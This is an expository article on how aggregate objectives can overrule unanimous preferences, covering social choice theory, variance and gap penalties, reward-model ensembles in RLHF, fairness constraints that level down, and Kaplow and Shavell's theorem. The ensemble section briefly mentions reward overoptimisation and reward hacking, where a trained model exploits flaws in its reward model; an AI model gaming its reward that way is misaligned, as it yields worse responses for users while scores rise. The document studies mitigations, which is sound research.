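# When an Aggregate Objective Overrules a Unanimous Preference: Pareto Violations in Social Choice and Reward Design

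## What it means for an objective to overrule a unanimous preference

Social choice theory studies how to combine several people's preferences or welfare into one collective ranking or decision. Designers of AI systems face the same kind of problem when they combine several reward functions (numerical scores that a system learns to maximise) into one. The combined ranking or score can place one option above another even when every person, or every reward function, ranks them the other way round.

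Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, share a garden, and their landlord must choose between two plans for it. Each person's utility is a number that measures how good a plan is for them. The landlord wants a high total utility but dislikes inequality, so he scores each plan by adding the two utilities and subtracting twice the gap between them.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Sum | Gap | Sum minus twice the gap |
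|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| y | 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Ana and Ben both prefer y, but the formula selects x. Ben gets 4 when he could have had 5, even though the penalty was presumably there to protect him.

### The terms

The *components* are the utility functions, reward functions or rankings being combined, such as Ana's and Ben's utilities. The *aggregate objective* is the function or rule that combines them and guides the choice, such as the landlord's formula. Components often stand in for people, but they don't have to. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for instance, treats the function that merges several rewards as a welfare function over a system's users. A *unanimity violation* occurs when every component ranks y above x, but the aggregate objective ranks x above y or chooses x when y is available.

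Two principles, both named after Vilfredo Pareto, forbid this. The *weak Pareto principle* requires the aggregate to prefer y to x if every component strictly prefers y to x. The *strong Pareto principle* requires the aggregate to prefer y to x if at least one component strictly prefers y and none prefers x. If plan y gave Ana 10 and Ben 4, the same as he gets from x, the weak principle would no longer apply, because Ben would be indifferent, but the strong principle would still require y. Any rule that satisfies the strong principle also satisfies the weak one, as *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) notes.

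An alternative *dominates* an option when it is better for at least one component and worse for none. An option is *Pareto efficient* when no available alternative dominates it. Efficiency depends on what is available, so plan x would be efficient if the landlord could not afford y.

Economists have mostly treated the weak principle as beyond dispute. Kenneth Arrow thought it "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). The principle is one of a short list of modest-looking conditions in the standard modern statement of Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of turning individual rankings into a social ranking can meet them all when there are three or more alternatives.

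### Misranking, dominated choices and false ties

The landlord's formula *misranks* x and y because it gives the higher value to the plan that both neighbours like less. Misranking may never affect a decision. If a third plan gave Ana and Ben 12 each, the formula would score it at 24 and the landlord would pick it, so the mistake about x and y would harm nobody unless the third plan became unavailable.

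Choosing a *dominated option* is a fault in the decision itself, which is distinct from a fault in a ranking. Bossert and Weymark's survey *Social Choice* (2006) states a separate condition for each. Methods that produce a ranking must satisfy the weak Pareto principle, while methods that pick directly from the available options must pick only Pareto optimal (efficient) ones. Someone who chooses by maximising an objective can pick a dominated option only if the objective ranks it above or level with the option that dominates it. A procedure that never produces a ranking, such as a fixed sequence of votes, can lead to a dominated option without any ranking being wrong.

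The remaining fault is a *false tie*, where the aggregate is indifferent between two options although everyone strictly prefers the same one. Plurality rule, which orders alternatives by how many voters put them first, can produce false ties. Suppose every voter ranks z first, y second and x last. Neither x nor y gets any first places, so plurality rule ties them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists this as a violation of the weak Pareto principle and attributes it to the rule's disregard of lower-ranked alternatives. Plurality rule can never put x strictly above y when every voter prefers y to x, because an option that everyone ranks below another gets no first places.

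A false tie breaks the weak principle, which requires a strict ranking, but it becomes a unanimity violation only when something else, such as a coin toss, selects the option everyone likes less. Some papers allow false ties. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), which concerns AI policies learned from human rankings, defines Pareto efficiency as giving a unanimously preferred answer *at least as much* probability as the other answer, so equal probabilities satisfy it.

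### Whatever maximises a monotone objective is efficient

An objective is *monotone* if its value rises whenever any component rises and none falls. Every option that maximises a monotone objective, over any set of available options, is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other available option dominates it.

Let x maximise the objective W over the available options, and suppose x were not efficient. Then some available y would be better for at least one component and worse for none. Because W is monotone, W(y) would exceed W(x), which contradicts the choice of x. So x is efficient.

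The argument requires no assumptions about the shape of the set of options or whether different people's utilities can be compared. *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (Tu, Kantas and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a well-known result and credits a textbook. *Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization* (Lampariello, Sagratella and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for problems in which the components are minimized, and applies its method to choosing a financial portfolio.

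Both papers also cover a weaker property. Some objectives are guaranteed to rise when every component rises, but not when only some rise and the rest stay the same. An outcome that maximises such an objective is "weakly" efficient, meaning that no available alternative is better for everyone, though one may be better for some people and worse for nobody. The smallest utility in the group is an objective of this kind. It is 3 for both (3, 3) and (9, 3), so a planner who maximises it may choose (3, 3), even though (9, 3) is better for the first person and no worse for the second.

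### If one person's gain lowers the objective, everyone can lose

Suppose that raising one person's utility, with everyone else's fixed, lowers the objective. The objective then overrules that person's preference, while the others are indifferent between the two options. Suppose the objective is also continuous, meaning that small enough changes in the utilities produce only small changes in its value. Then everyone else's utility can also be raised slightly while the objective stays below its original value, so it overrules a preference that everyone shares.

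Let u be the starting utilities and v the utilities after one person's gain, with W(v) less than W(u). Suppose we add the same small amount to everyone's utility in v. Since W is continuous, its value stays below W(u) if the amount is small enough. Everyone is strictly better off than in u, because one person has the original gain plus the addition and the others have the addition. The objective therefore ranks an option with utilities u above an option that everyone prefers.

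The garden plans follow these steps. Plan x has utilities (4, 4) and value 8. Raising Ana's utility alone to 9 lowers the value to 13 minus 10, which is 3. Adding 1 to each neighbour's utility then gives plan y, with utilities (10, 5) and a value of 5, which is still less than 8.

When rooftop solar panels could feed in more power than a local grid can carry, the operator has to limit some households' output, and several published rules try to do this fairly. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (Matt, Shilov and Bolognani, 2026) examines a rule that minimises the Gini index, a measure of inequality that for two people equals the gap between their utilities divided by the sum. The index is 0 for utilities (1, 1) and 1/3 for (2, 1), so the rule prefers (1, 1) and cuts the first household's output to no one's benefit. This violates only the strong Pareto principle, because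 the second household is indifferent. If the better option gave (2.1, 1.1) instead, its index would be about 0.31, still above 0, and the rule would overrule both households.

The argument shows only that a violating pair of options is possible. Whether a violation occurs depends on which options exist, and there may be none if the available utility levels are too coarse. Take the spiteful objective 10 times Ben's utility minus Ana's, and let utilities be whole numbers from 0 to 9. If both neighbours gain, Ben's gain adds at least 10 and Ana's subtracts at most 9. The objective therefore never contradicts a preference that both hold strictly, although it counts every gain of Ana's as a loss. If fractions are allowed, moving from (0, 0) to (9, 0.5), with Ana's utility listed first, benefits both but lowers the objective from 0 to minus 4. A designer who tests an objective on a handful of options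 and finds no violation has therefore learned little about it.

A related theorem by the economist Kevin Roberts derives the function from the social ranking. It covers methods of ranking social states that respect the Pareto condition, satisfy a form of continuity, and rank any two states using only people's utilities in those two. Roberts argued that every such method has a continuous, monotonic function of the utilities such that society strictly prefers any change that raises the function. Hammond (2021) found a counterexample to Roberts' original statement of the theorem and published a minor correction in *Roberts’ weak welfarism theorem*.

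### Weighted sums

The commonest aggregate objective multiplies each component by a weight and adds the results. If all the weights are positive, the sum is monotone, because a gain for anyone adds a positive amount and nothing else changes. By the lemma, whatever maximises it is efficient. This holds for any positive weights, including badly chosen ones, and it survives a change in the units in which someone measures one person's utility. (Why the aggregate should be a weighted sum in the first place is a separate matter, on which the economist John Harsanyi's theorem about shared risks is the classic argument.)

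A weighted sum violates the strong Pareto principle if anyone's weight is zero. Suppose Ana has weight 1 and Ben has weight 0. Then (5, 2) and (5, 9) both score 5, even though Ben is better off by 7 in the second and Ana is no worse off. The weak principle still holds as long as at least one weight is positive and none is negative, because when everybody gains, someone with a positive weight gains and the sum rises. If anyone's weight is negative, the sum falls when only that person gains, and the argument of the previous section applies.

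A formula can give some people's utilities zero weight even if it does not look like a weighted sum. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) describes a welfare function that is unaffected by changes in the utilities of persons 2 and 3 within a certain region. Infinitely many outcomes then maximise the function, including some that differ greatly for those two people. The paper breaks the ties by adding their utilities, multiplied by a small positive number. The generalised Gini function, which sorts utilities and gives each rank its own weight, has the same problem when some weights are zero. According to *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), positive weights keep it consistent with Pareto dominance, while a weight of 1 on the worst-off rank and 0 on the others turns it into the maximin rule, which depends only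 on the smallest utility. Under maximin, (9, 3) and (3, 3) both score 3, but with 0.01 in place of the zeros, (9, 3) scores 3.09 and (3, 3) scores 3.03.

Very small weights protect people less than larger ones do, because real searches rarely find the exact maximum. If a search stops within 0.1 of the highest attainable weighted sum, switching to an available option that dominates the chosen one can add at most 0.1 to that sum. This limits the missed gain to 0.2 units of utility for a person with weight 0.5, but only to 10 units for a person with weight 0.01.

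Positively weighted sums also miss some efficient options. Suppose the available outcomes are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). All three are efficient, but no weights select (4, 4). If the weights add up to 1, the larger one is at least 0.5, so one of the other outcomes scores at least 5, while (4, 4) scores 4. The problem can remain even when every compromise between outcomes is available. If the attainable utilities form a round disc, its rightmost point is efficient because every other point is worse for the first person, yet it maximises only the sum that gives the second person weight zero. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) relates such points to the difficulty of keeping every weight positive when aggregation is only approximately utilitarian. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) show that the efficient outcomes are exactly those found by maximising a sum with nonnegative weights,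 then maximising another sum among the options that tied, and continuing for finitely many rounds until all the weights are positive.

### How little efficiency asks

Efficiency is a minimal demand. If two people each want as many of ten coins as possible, every division that hands out all ten is efficient, including the one that gives a single person everything. A dictator's favourite option is also efficient if the dictator has only one favourite, because any change makes the dictator worse off. If the dictator is indifferent between two favourites, one of them may dominate the other, which is the zero-weight problem again. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, show that the weak principle even leads to dictatorship in one setting. When each person's utility has a meaningful zero but no unit in common with anyone else's, and can be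 negative or positive, a continuous social ordering that satisfies the weak principle must be strongly dictatorial. The Pareto principles also don't rank any two options on which people disagree, and most important decisions involve such pairs.

An objective that increases with every component and depends on nothing else will not overrule a unanimous preference between fully known outcomes. Violations can arise when one of these conditions fails. The objective may decrease when someone gains, as it can with a variance penalty. It may include terms for things other than individual utilities. Outcomes may be uncertain, and judging options by people's prospects can then give a different answer from judging them by how people end up. People may disagree about the probabilities or discount future rewards at different rates. A group that votes in stages may choose an option that every member likes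 less than one they rejected. A reward model, which developers train on people's comparisons to score an AI system's responses, may fit those comparisons in a way that reverses one on which everyone agreed.

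## Formulas that penalise a gain: variance, gaps and products

An objective that penalises spread can fall when somebody gains, because a gain for someone already ahead increases the spread. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance of the components from their mean. A planner who uses it scores each option as the mean minus L times the variance, where L is a positive number that sets the weight on spread.

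### How far ahead is too far

Suppose one component, u, rises by a very small amount, and let m be the mean of all n components. The mean rises by 1/n of that amount. The variance equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so it changes by 2(u − m)/n times the amount. Subtracting L times the change in variance from the change in the mean gives the rate at which the objective changes:

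(1/n) × (1 − 2L(u − m))

This is negative whenever u exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2L). From there on, each further gain for that person lowers the objective.

With L = 0.5, the threshold is 1. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 1 under one option, and Ana gets 2 and Ben gets 10 under another. The option (1, 1) has mean 1 and variance 0, so it scores 1. The option (2, 10) has mean 6 and variance 16, so it scores 6 − 0.5 × 16 = −2. The formula therefore ranks (1, 1) above (2, 10), even though both people get more under (2, 10).

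Starting from (2, 2), raising only Ben's utility increases the score from 2 to a peak of 2.5, which it reaches when Ben has 4 and is 1 above the mean. Any further gain for Ben lowers the score. It is back to 2 when he has 6, and below the score of (1, 1) once he has more than about 7.5.

A smaller L raises the threshold but does not remove it. With L = 0.01, a violation can occur only if somebody is more than 50 above the mean, which is still possible if utilities have no upper limit. If a planner multiplies every utility by 10, the mean grows tenfold and the variance a hundredfold, so the same L penalises variance ten times as heavily relative to the mean. A planner who knows the range of the utilities can choose an L that rules out violations. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, nobody can be a full unit above the mean, so any L up to 0.5 is safe for any number of people.

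### Gap penalties have a safe range

The mean minus c times the gap behaves better. For two people, let a be the smaller utility and b the larger. Then

(a + b)/2 − c(b − a) = (1/2 + c)a + (1/2 − c)b

The formula is a weighted sum in which the better-off person has weight 1/2 − c. This weight is positive when c is below 1/2, which makes the objective monotone however far apart the two people are, and negative when c is above 1/2. The landlord in the garden example added the utilities and subtracted twice the gap, which is equivalent to using the mean with c = 1, so he gave the better-off neighbour a negative weight.

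A value of c slightly above 1/2 may pass a test on a particular pair of options. With c = 0.6, the option (2, 10) scores 1.2 and correctly beats (1, 1). But (2, 20) scores 0.2 and loses to (1, 1).

The threshold also depends on the number of people. If the gap is the distance between the best-off and the worst-off of n people, a gain to the best-off person widens the gap by the full gain but raises the mean by only 1/n of it, so the penalty is unsafe when c exceeds 1/n. A value of c = 0.4 is safe for a household of two, but in a village of a hundred the penalty on a gain at the top is forty times the reward.

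### Maximin errs only in ties

At c = 1/2 the better-off person's weight is zero, and the formula gives the smaller of the two utilities. This is the maximin rule, which rises whenever everyone gains and so cannot reverse a strict unanimous preference. Its only fault is the kind of tie described earlier, as between (1, 1) and (1, 5).

Leximin fixes this by comparing the worst-off positions first and, if they are equal, the second worst-off, and so on up the list. Both options above have a lowest utility of 1, so leximin ranks (1, 5) higher because its second utility is higher. Leximin always ranks one option above another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. When each option's utilities are sorted from lowest to highest, the better option's are at least as high at every position and higher at one or more, so it has the higher utility at the first position where the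 two lists differ.

The price is some inconvenience. When utilities can vary continuously, no assignment of a single number to each option reproduces the leximin ranking, so a program that uses it has to compare sorted lists. Leximin also prefers (1.01, 1.01) to (1, 1000). Many people find that extreme, but it overrules nobody unanimously, since the first person does prefer it. (Maximin meets a different problem when outcomes are uncertain, which belongs with the discussion of shared risks.)

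### The Nash product outside its domain

John Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the agreement with the largest product of gains, where a person's gain is what they get from the agreement minus what they would get without one. The product is monotone as long as all the gains are positive. This condition holds in Nash's theory, which covers only agreements that both sides prefer to having none.

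The product can misrank options that leave people worse off. If both people gain 1, the product is 1. If one loses 2 and the other loses 3, the product is (−2) × (−3) = 6, so the rule picks the option that harms both. Errors can also occur when only one person loses. With gains of −2 and 1 the product is −2, and if the second person's gain rises to 3 the product falls to −6. If one person's gain is exactly zero, the product is zero whatever the others gain, so (0, 5) and (0, 9) tie.

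Rewards in machine learning are often negative, so this is an easy mistake to make in code. A program that multiplies the gains will return 6 without an error. Adding their logarithms is safer, because the program will fail on a negative input. The designer can also measure gains from a floor lower than any attainable utility, which makes every gain positive and the product monotone, but the choice then depends on the floor. Measured from 0, (4, 4) beats (1, 9) by 16 to 9. Measured from −10, (1, 9) wins by 209 to 196. Neither choice overrules a unanimous preference, but the designer needs to justify the floor.

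### Ensembles of reward models

Variance penalties are used prominently in training language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates people's judgement, so after a certain point its scores keep rising while the responses get worse, a problem called overoptimisation. One remedy is to train an ensemble of several reward models and be cautious where they disagree.

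*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance (λ is the L used above). The five reward models were trained on identical data with different random seeds. A much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for people's true preferences. In some runs, 25% of the comparisons were deliberately mislabelled to imitate the rate at which human raters disagree.

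They tested the rules with best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the system generates many responses (up to 12,500 here) and returns the one with the highest score. Neither the lowest-score rule nor the variance rule overoptimised, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, both cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the original language model eliminated it. Without an ensemble, the drift penalty had to be 20 times larger to eliminate overoptimisation, and performance fell.

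The best λ for best-of-n sampling was 0.5. At that value, the variance rule penalises an increase in a model's score once that score is more than one unit above the ensemble's mean. Suppose all five models score response x at 1, while four score response y at 2 and the fifth scores it at 10.

| Rule | Score of x | Score of y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 3.6 | y |
| Lowest score | 1 | 2 | y |
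| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1 | −1.52 | x |

Every model rates y above x, but the variance rule chooses x. If the fifth model had also given y a 2, the rule would have scored y at 2 and chosen it. How often this happens with real responses depends on how widely the scores spread, and reward scores have no natural scale.

### Does it matter if the components are only estimates?

One defence of the objective is that the five models are noisy estimates of a single quantity, the quality of the response, rather than five people, so overruling them wrongs nobody. Disagreement among them is then evidence that the response is unlike the training data, and for such a response even the lowest of the five scores may be too high. This description fits the experiment by Coste and colleagues, where the models differed only in their random seeds.

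We think the defence succeeds in showing that a unanimity violation among estimates is not in itself an injustice. Whether the variance rule uses the estimates well is less clear. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious score from a probability distribution over the reward r:

−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

Here E is the average over the distribution, and β is a positive number, with smaller values giving more weight to low scores. The formula approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. Expanding it and stopping after the second term gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

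The full formula rises whenever any score rises, because a higher r makes e^(−r/β) smaller. With β = 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, it gives x a value of 1 and y about 2.22, so y wins. The reversal in the table therefore comes from dropping the later terms, and a designer could keep the caution and avoid the reversal by using the full formula.

A supporter of the variance rule can answer that the five scores are only a sample from a wider range of plausible values. If those values follow a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the five scores, about a fifth of them lie below 1. The variance rule is also exact for a normal distribution, so −1.52 would be the right cautious score for y. But a normal distribution is symmetric, so one surprisingly high score counts as evidence for equally surprising low ones. Four models that give a score of 2 and one that gives 10 are weak evidence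 that such low values are plausible.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that the members of an ensemble share some failures even when they come from different pretraining runs. Where all the models make the same mistake, the variance is small and the penalty has little effect. The paper also reports a small experiment, with three random seeds, in which disagreement between models was a poor guide to which examples to label, and notes a similar finding by Gleave and Irving (2022).

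Penalising uncertainty can also hold back good responses. In a summarisation experiment in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), training on the ensemble's mean reward led to significant overoptimisation, and an uncertainty penalty eliminated it. The paper suggests, however, that the penalty may limit exploration of unfamiliar outputs, good or bad.

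Later work still uses both cautious rules. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes the lowest-score and variance rules among its comparison methods. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) treats each member of an ensemble as an independent estimate of the true reward and takes the lowest estimate, a rule that cannot reverse a strict unanimous ranking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) replaces the ensemble with a single reward model and a penalty from a second network, which is trained to predict features taken from the reward model. It reports better resistance to reward hacking than its baselines. Because that penalty isn't a function of several scores, it is closer to the extra terms that the next section covers.

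This defence of the variance penalty does not carry over to settings where the components stand for different people or different aims. Suppose each of five reward models represents a different group of users, and four groups somewhat prefer response y while the fifth strongly prefers it. The fifth group's strong preference is a reason to choose y, but the variance penalty lowers y's score because of it.

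### Fairness constraints that make every group worse off

Group-fairness rules in machine learning limit how much some rate can differ between groups. *Demographic parity* requires a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories, such as "approve" and "reject") to approve the same share of each group. *Equal opportunity* requires equal recall, the share of actual positive cases that the classifier identifies. These rules don't limit the rate itself, so approving nobody satisfies demographic parity as well as approving everybody does.

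In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) studied what happens as such a rule gets stricter. They trained a linear support vector machine on the Adult dataset of census income records. A tolerance ε capped how strongly the classifier's output could vary with sex. They measured each group's welfare by the share of its members who received a positive decision, and the learner's welfare by its training loss.

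As the fairness tolerance ε shrinks, the classifier's boundary moves continuously, but decisions change only at certain breakpoints. Between them, the learner does worse and nobody's decision changes. At some breakpoints a person loses a positive decision and nobody gains one, and a series of these losses that affects both groups leaves both worse off. Hu and Chen prove that always preferring the classifier with the smaller ε violates the Pareto principle, and their welfare curves for the Adult data include cases where a less fair classifier dominates a "fairer" one. The result depends on counting every positive decision as a benefit, which is reasonable for a job offer but doubtful for a loan that the borrower can't repay.

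Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, reached a broader result about different components. They imagined a college that can admit a fixed share of its applicants, and decision makers who all value graduation but differ in how much they value diversity. One fairness definition they examined, counterfactual equalized odds, requires the college to admit the same share of each racial group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not.

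Their theorem states that for almost every distribution of applicants, and for any policy that meets this definition, there is another feasible policy that all of these decision makers prefer. An efficient policy must admit each group's applicants above some threshold. The condition on future graduates ties the groups' thresholds together, and the number of places then fixes them all, so the condition on future non-graduates can hold only by coincidence.

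In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, each policy constrained by a fairness definition produced fewer graduates and a less diverse class than another available policy. Two of the definitions, counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness, required the college to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of preparation.

The unanimity here is among decision makers, and an applicant with poor test scores may well prefer the lottery. The theorem also does not cover decision makers who care about the fairness condition for its own sake. It shows that the constraints defeat the two goals that usually motivate them, but not that every affected person would be better off without them.

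### How often does levelling down happen?

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call it *levelling down* when a fairness method closes a gap by lowering performance, whether for all groups or just for those that were doing better. Levelling down violates unanimity only if every group loses. When they ran the standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, performance fell for the advantaged group and rose for the disadvantaged one. The groups disagree about such a change, so the Pareto principles do not rank it against the original.

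This pattern arises because a developer usually maximises accuracy subject to equality between the groups. Changing the decisions about which the classifier is least confident closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy, and both groups contain such cases. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the harm with an imaginary cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients. The developers first raise recall for Black patients as far as they can, then close the remaining gap by lowering recall for white patients. That last step leaves some white patients undiagnosed without helping any Black patients, so it violates the strong Pareto principle.

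Some of the evidence that Mittelstadt and colleagues review shows losses for every group. Zietlow and colleagues (2022) found that most fairness methods in computer vision improved equal opportunity by lowering average recall for every group across a range of tasks. None of the methods had used held-out data to estimate error rates, and Mittelstadt and colleagues think the likely cause was that the models got worse overall.

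Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, gives a more recent measurement on four prediction tasks from US census surveys. One method, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group to equalise error rates, lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both in the whole population and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. This is expected from the method's design, because it can only use error rates that every group can attain, so the least favourable group sets the limit.

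But Tomar also found that an auditor would rarely recommend these settings. Of the cases in which the method narrowed a gap by race or sex, only 1.7% stayed within one point of the unconstrained model's accuracy. Among those, 61.7% made things worse for some combination of race and sex. Rerunning the unconstrained model with a different random seed did so at a rate of 55.0%, and the difference was within the margin of error. So the damage is large when developers enforce equality regardless of accuracy, but it is hard to detect when they also require the model to stay accurate.

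Levelling down may also have occurred in a deployed system. Meta changed its ad delivery under a legal settlement so that the audience for certain ads would vary less by demographic group. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found, in experiments with real ads, that the system reduced the variance measured under the settlement but also raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer ads for opportunities. The fall in total exposure doesn't establish that every group lost, but the settlement's metrics would not have detected such a loss.

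### Floors and no-harm conditions

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose to replace equality with a minimum rate for every group. Lowering a group's rate never helps to satisfy a minimum, so the incentive to level down disappears. On the Adult training data, raising the minimum lifted the disadvantaged group's rate of positive decisions until it matched the advantaged group's, and after that both rose together. But accuracy there was typically lower than under an ordinary equality constraint with the same remaining gap.

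Other proposals keep the equality requirement and add a guarantee against harm. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) adds a no-harm condition to group fairness. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests requiring equal expected utilities while guaranteeing each group at least what it would get without any fairness requirement, and claims that this combination respects the Pareto principle.

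That claim is too strong if the baseline is the only safeguard. Suppose two groups would get 4 and 5 without a fairness requirement, and the developer can also choose (5, 5) or (6, 8). Both leave each group at least as well off as the baseline, but the rule selects (5, 5) because only that option is equal, even though both groups prefer (6, 8). The baseline prevents levelling down from the starting point, but the rule can still reject an improvement that everyone would welcome.

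### The levelling-down objection and Temkin's reply

Philosophers have debated the same problem as an objection to egalitarianism. If equality is good in itself, then making the better off worse off, with no benefit to anyone, improves matters in at least one respect. Mittelstadt and colleagues repeat an example from Christiano and Braynen in which a lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one of them goes overboard. Letting all three drown would be more equal than losing one. Critics object that this outcome is in no way better, because it is better for nobody.

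The last step relies on the person-affecting view, the premise that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Larry Temkin, whose book *Inequality* (1993) defends egalitarianism, rejects this premise. In one of his counterexamples, the wicked fare better in the afterlife than the good. Something seems wrong with this, even if correcting it would only make the wicked worse off and benefit nobody. If desert can matter in this way, so can equality. Temkin adds that equality is not all that matters, so an egalitarian can hold that a levelled-down outcome is better in one respect but worse overall, and therefore refuse to bring it about.

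We find Temkin's argument a good answer to the charge that egalitarianism is absurd, though the desert example will not persuade someone who thinks that punishment also needs a beneficiary. The argument gives little support to a formula that selects the levelled-down option. A planner who uses the mean minus c times the gap gives equality real weight at c = 0.3 and never overrules two people who agree, but at c = 1 equality can outweigh a gain to both. Temkin's argument makes the choice of 0.3 coherent, but a planner who chooses 1 needs a further argument that equality is worth that much.

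Mittelstadt and colleagues also consider the argument that levelling down can have good indirect effects. In 1971 the US Supreme Court allowed Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools rather than integrate them, which took a benefit from white residents and insulted Black residents without giving them anything. By contrast, when Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, many gay and lesbian residents welcomed the decision as a step towards equal treatment. If the utilities include that benefit, the suspension was better for some people, so there was no unanimous preference to overrule.

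## Objectives that count something besides individual utilities

An objective can also overrule a unanimous preference because it includes a term for something other than individual utilities. A tax authority may give weight to treating similar people alike, a legislature to making punishments fit crimes, and an AI developer to keeping a trained model close to the one that training started from. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved that any objective with such a term overrules a unanimous preference in at least one case, as long as the objective meets some technical conditions.

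### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

A method of assessing policies is *welfarist* if it depends only on people's utilities, so that two outcomes which give each person the same utility always get the same score. Welfarist methods don't have to add the utilities. Maximin and the landlord's formula from the garden example are both welfarist, because they can be computed from the utilities alone. A method that rewards merit for its own sake is not welfarist.

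Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, consider functions that assign a single number to each complete description of the world and are continuous in the amount of at least one good. If such a function is not welfarist, it ranks some state above another that every person strictly prefers.

The proof is short:

1. Because the function is not welfarist, there are two states, A and B, that give each person the same utility although A scores higher.
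2. Take a good that everyone wants more of, such as money, and give everyone a little more of it in B. Call the result B+.
3. Everyone prefers B+ to B. Since each person is equally well off in A and B, everyone also prefers B+ to A.
4. By continuity, if the added amount is small enough, B+ still scores below A.

Suppose a legislator chooses between two penal codes for Ana and Ben by adding their utilities under each code, plus 1 if the code's punishments fit the crimes. Both codes give Ana and Ben a utility of 5 each, but only code A's punishments fit the crimes, so A scores 11 and B scores 10. Now suppose B costs less to run, and refunding the savings raises each person's utility under B to 5.2. B now scores 10.4, so the legislator still chooses A even though Ana and Ben both prefer B.

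The legislator's mistake is limited, because B wins once the refund is worth more than 0.5 each to Ana and Ben. If an extra term can vary by at most 1, it can reduce their total utility by at most 1, so a designer can work out the group's largest possible loss from the term's range. If the term has no upper limit, the possible loss is also unlimited.

If Ana and Ben themselves care whether punishments fit crimes, their utilities already reflect it, and the legislator's extra point counts the same concern again. Kaplow and Shavell's criticism also applies when, as here, a method includes something that matters to people but weighs it differently than they do.

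### What the critics dispute

Critics in the published exchange found no mistake in the proof but disputed how much it rules out. The law professor Howard Chang, who had read the result as a working paper, argued in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) that a theory can give weight to fairness and still respect every unanimous preference. It only has to rank the Pareto principle above its other principles, so that fairness decides matters on which people disagree.

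Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, identified two assumptions that the theorem needs. The first is continuity. Suppose the legislator ranks codes by total utility and uses the fit of punishments only to break ties. If codes A and B both give Ana and Ben (5, 5), A wins because its punishments fit better, but any refund to both of them under B, however small, puts B ahead. This ranking uses non-utility information and never overrules a preference that Ana and Ben share. The theorem doesn't rule it out because the ranking isn't continuous.

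The second assumption is independence, which requires the ranking of two options to depend only on those two options. The theorem assumes this implicitly, because a function from states to numbers scores each state regardless of what else is available. Chang's main proposal drops independence. It uses a fairness ranking to find the fairest available option, then ranks above that option only those that everybody prefers to it. In effect, each person has a right to the fairest option, which the group can waive only unanimously.

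Kaplow and Shavell replied that under such a rule the smallest saving in administrative costs can outweigh any amount of unfairness, and they called violations of independence absurd. Chang answered that the saving outweighs unfairness only if everyone agrees to it, and that fairness otherwise outweighs any concern with welfare. Kaplow and Shavell also argued that a "symmetric case", an imaginary world in which everyone is in the same position, is enough by itself to establish a conflict between fairness and the Pareto principle. Chang responded that everyone in that world could agree to waive their claims, but that such complete agreement is rare in the actual world.

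The tie-breaking rule gives fairness almost no influence, since exact ties in total utility are rare. Chang's waivable rights give it a large role, because people disagree about almost every real policy. Their drawback is that they depend on which other options are available, and this dependence matters in the dispute over individual rights below.

In a comment on the theorem, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) raised a further objection, about the meaning of "welfarism". Social choice theorists often use the word to mean both that decisions within a society must depend only on people's utilities and that the formula for combining utilities must not change between societies for reasons unrelated to welfare. They accept that the theorem establishes the first restriction when the utility functions in a society are fixed, but argue that the second needs further assumptions, including independence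 and transitivity (if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C).

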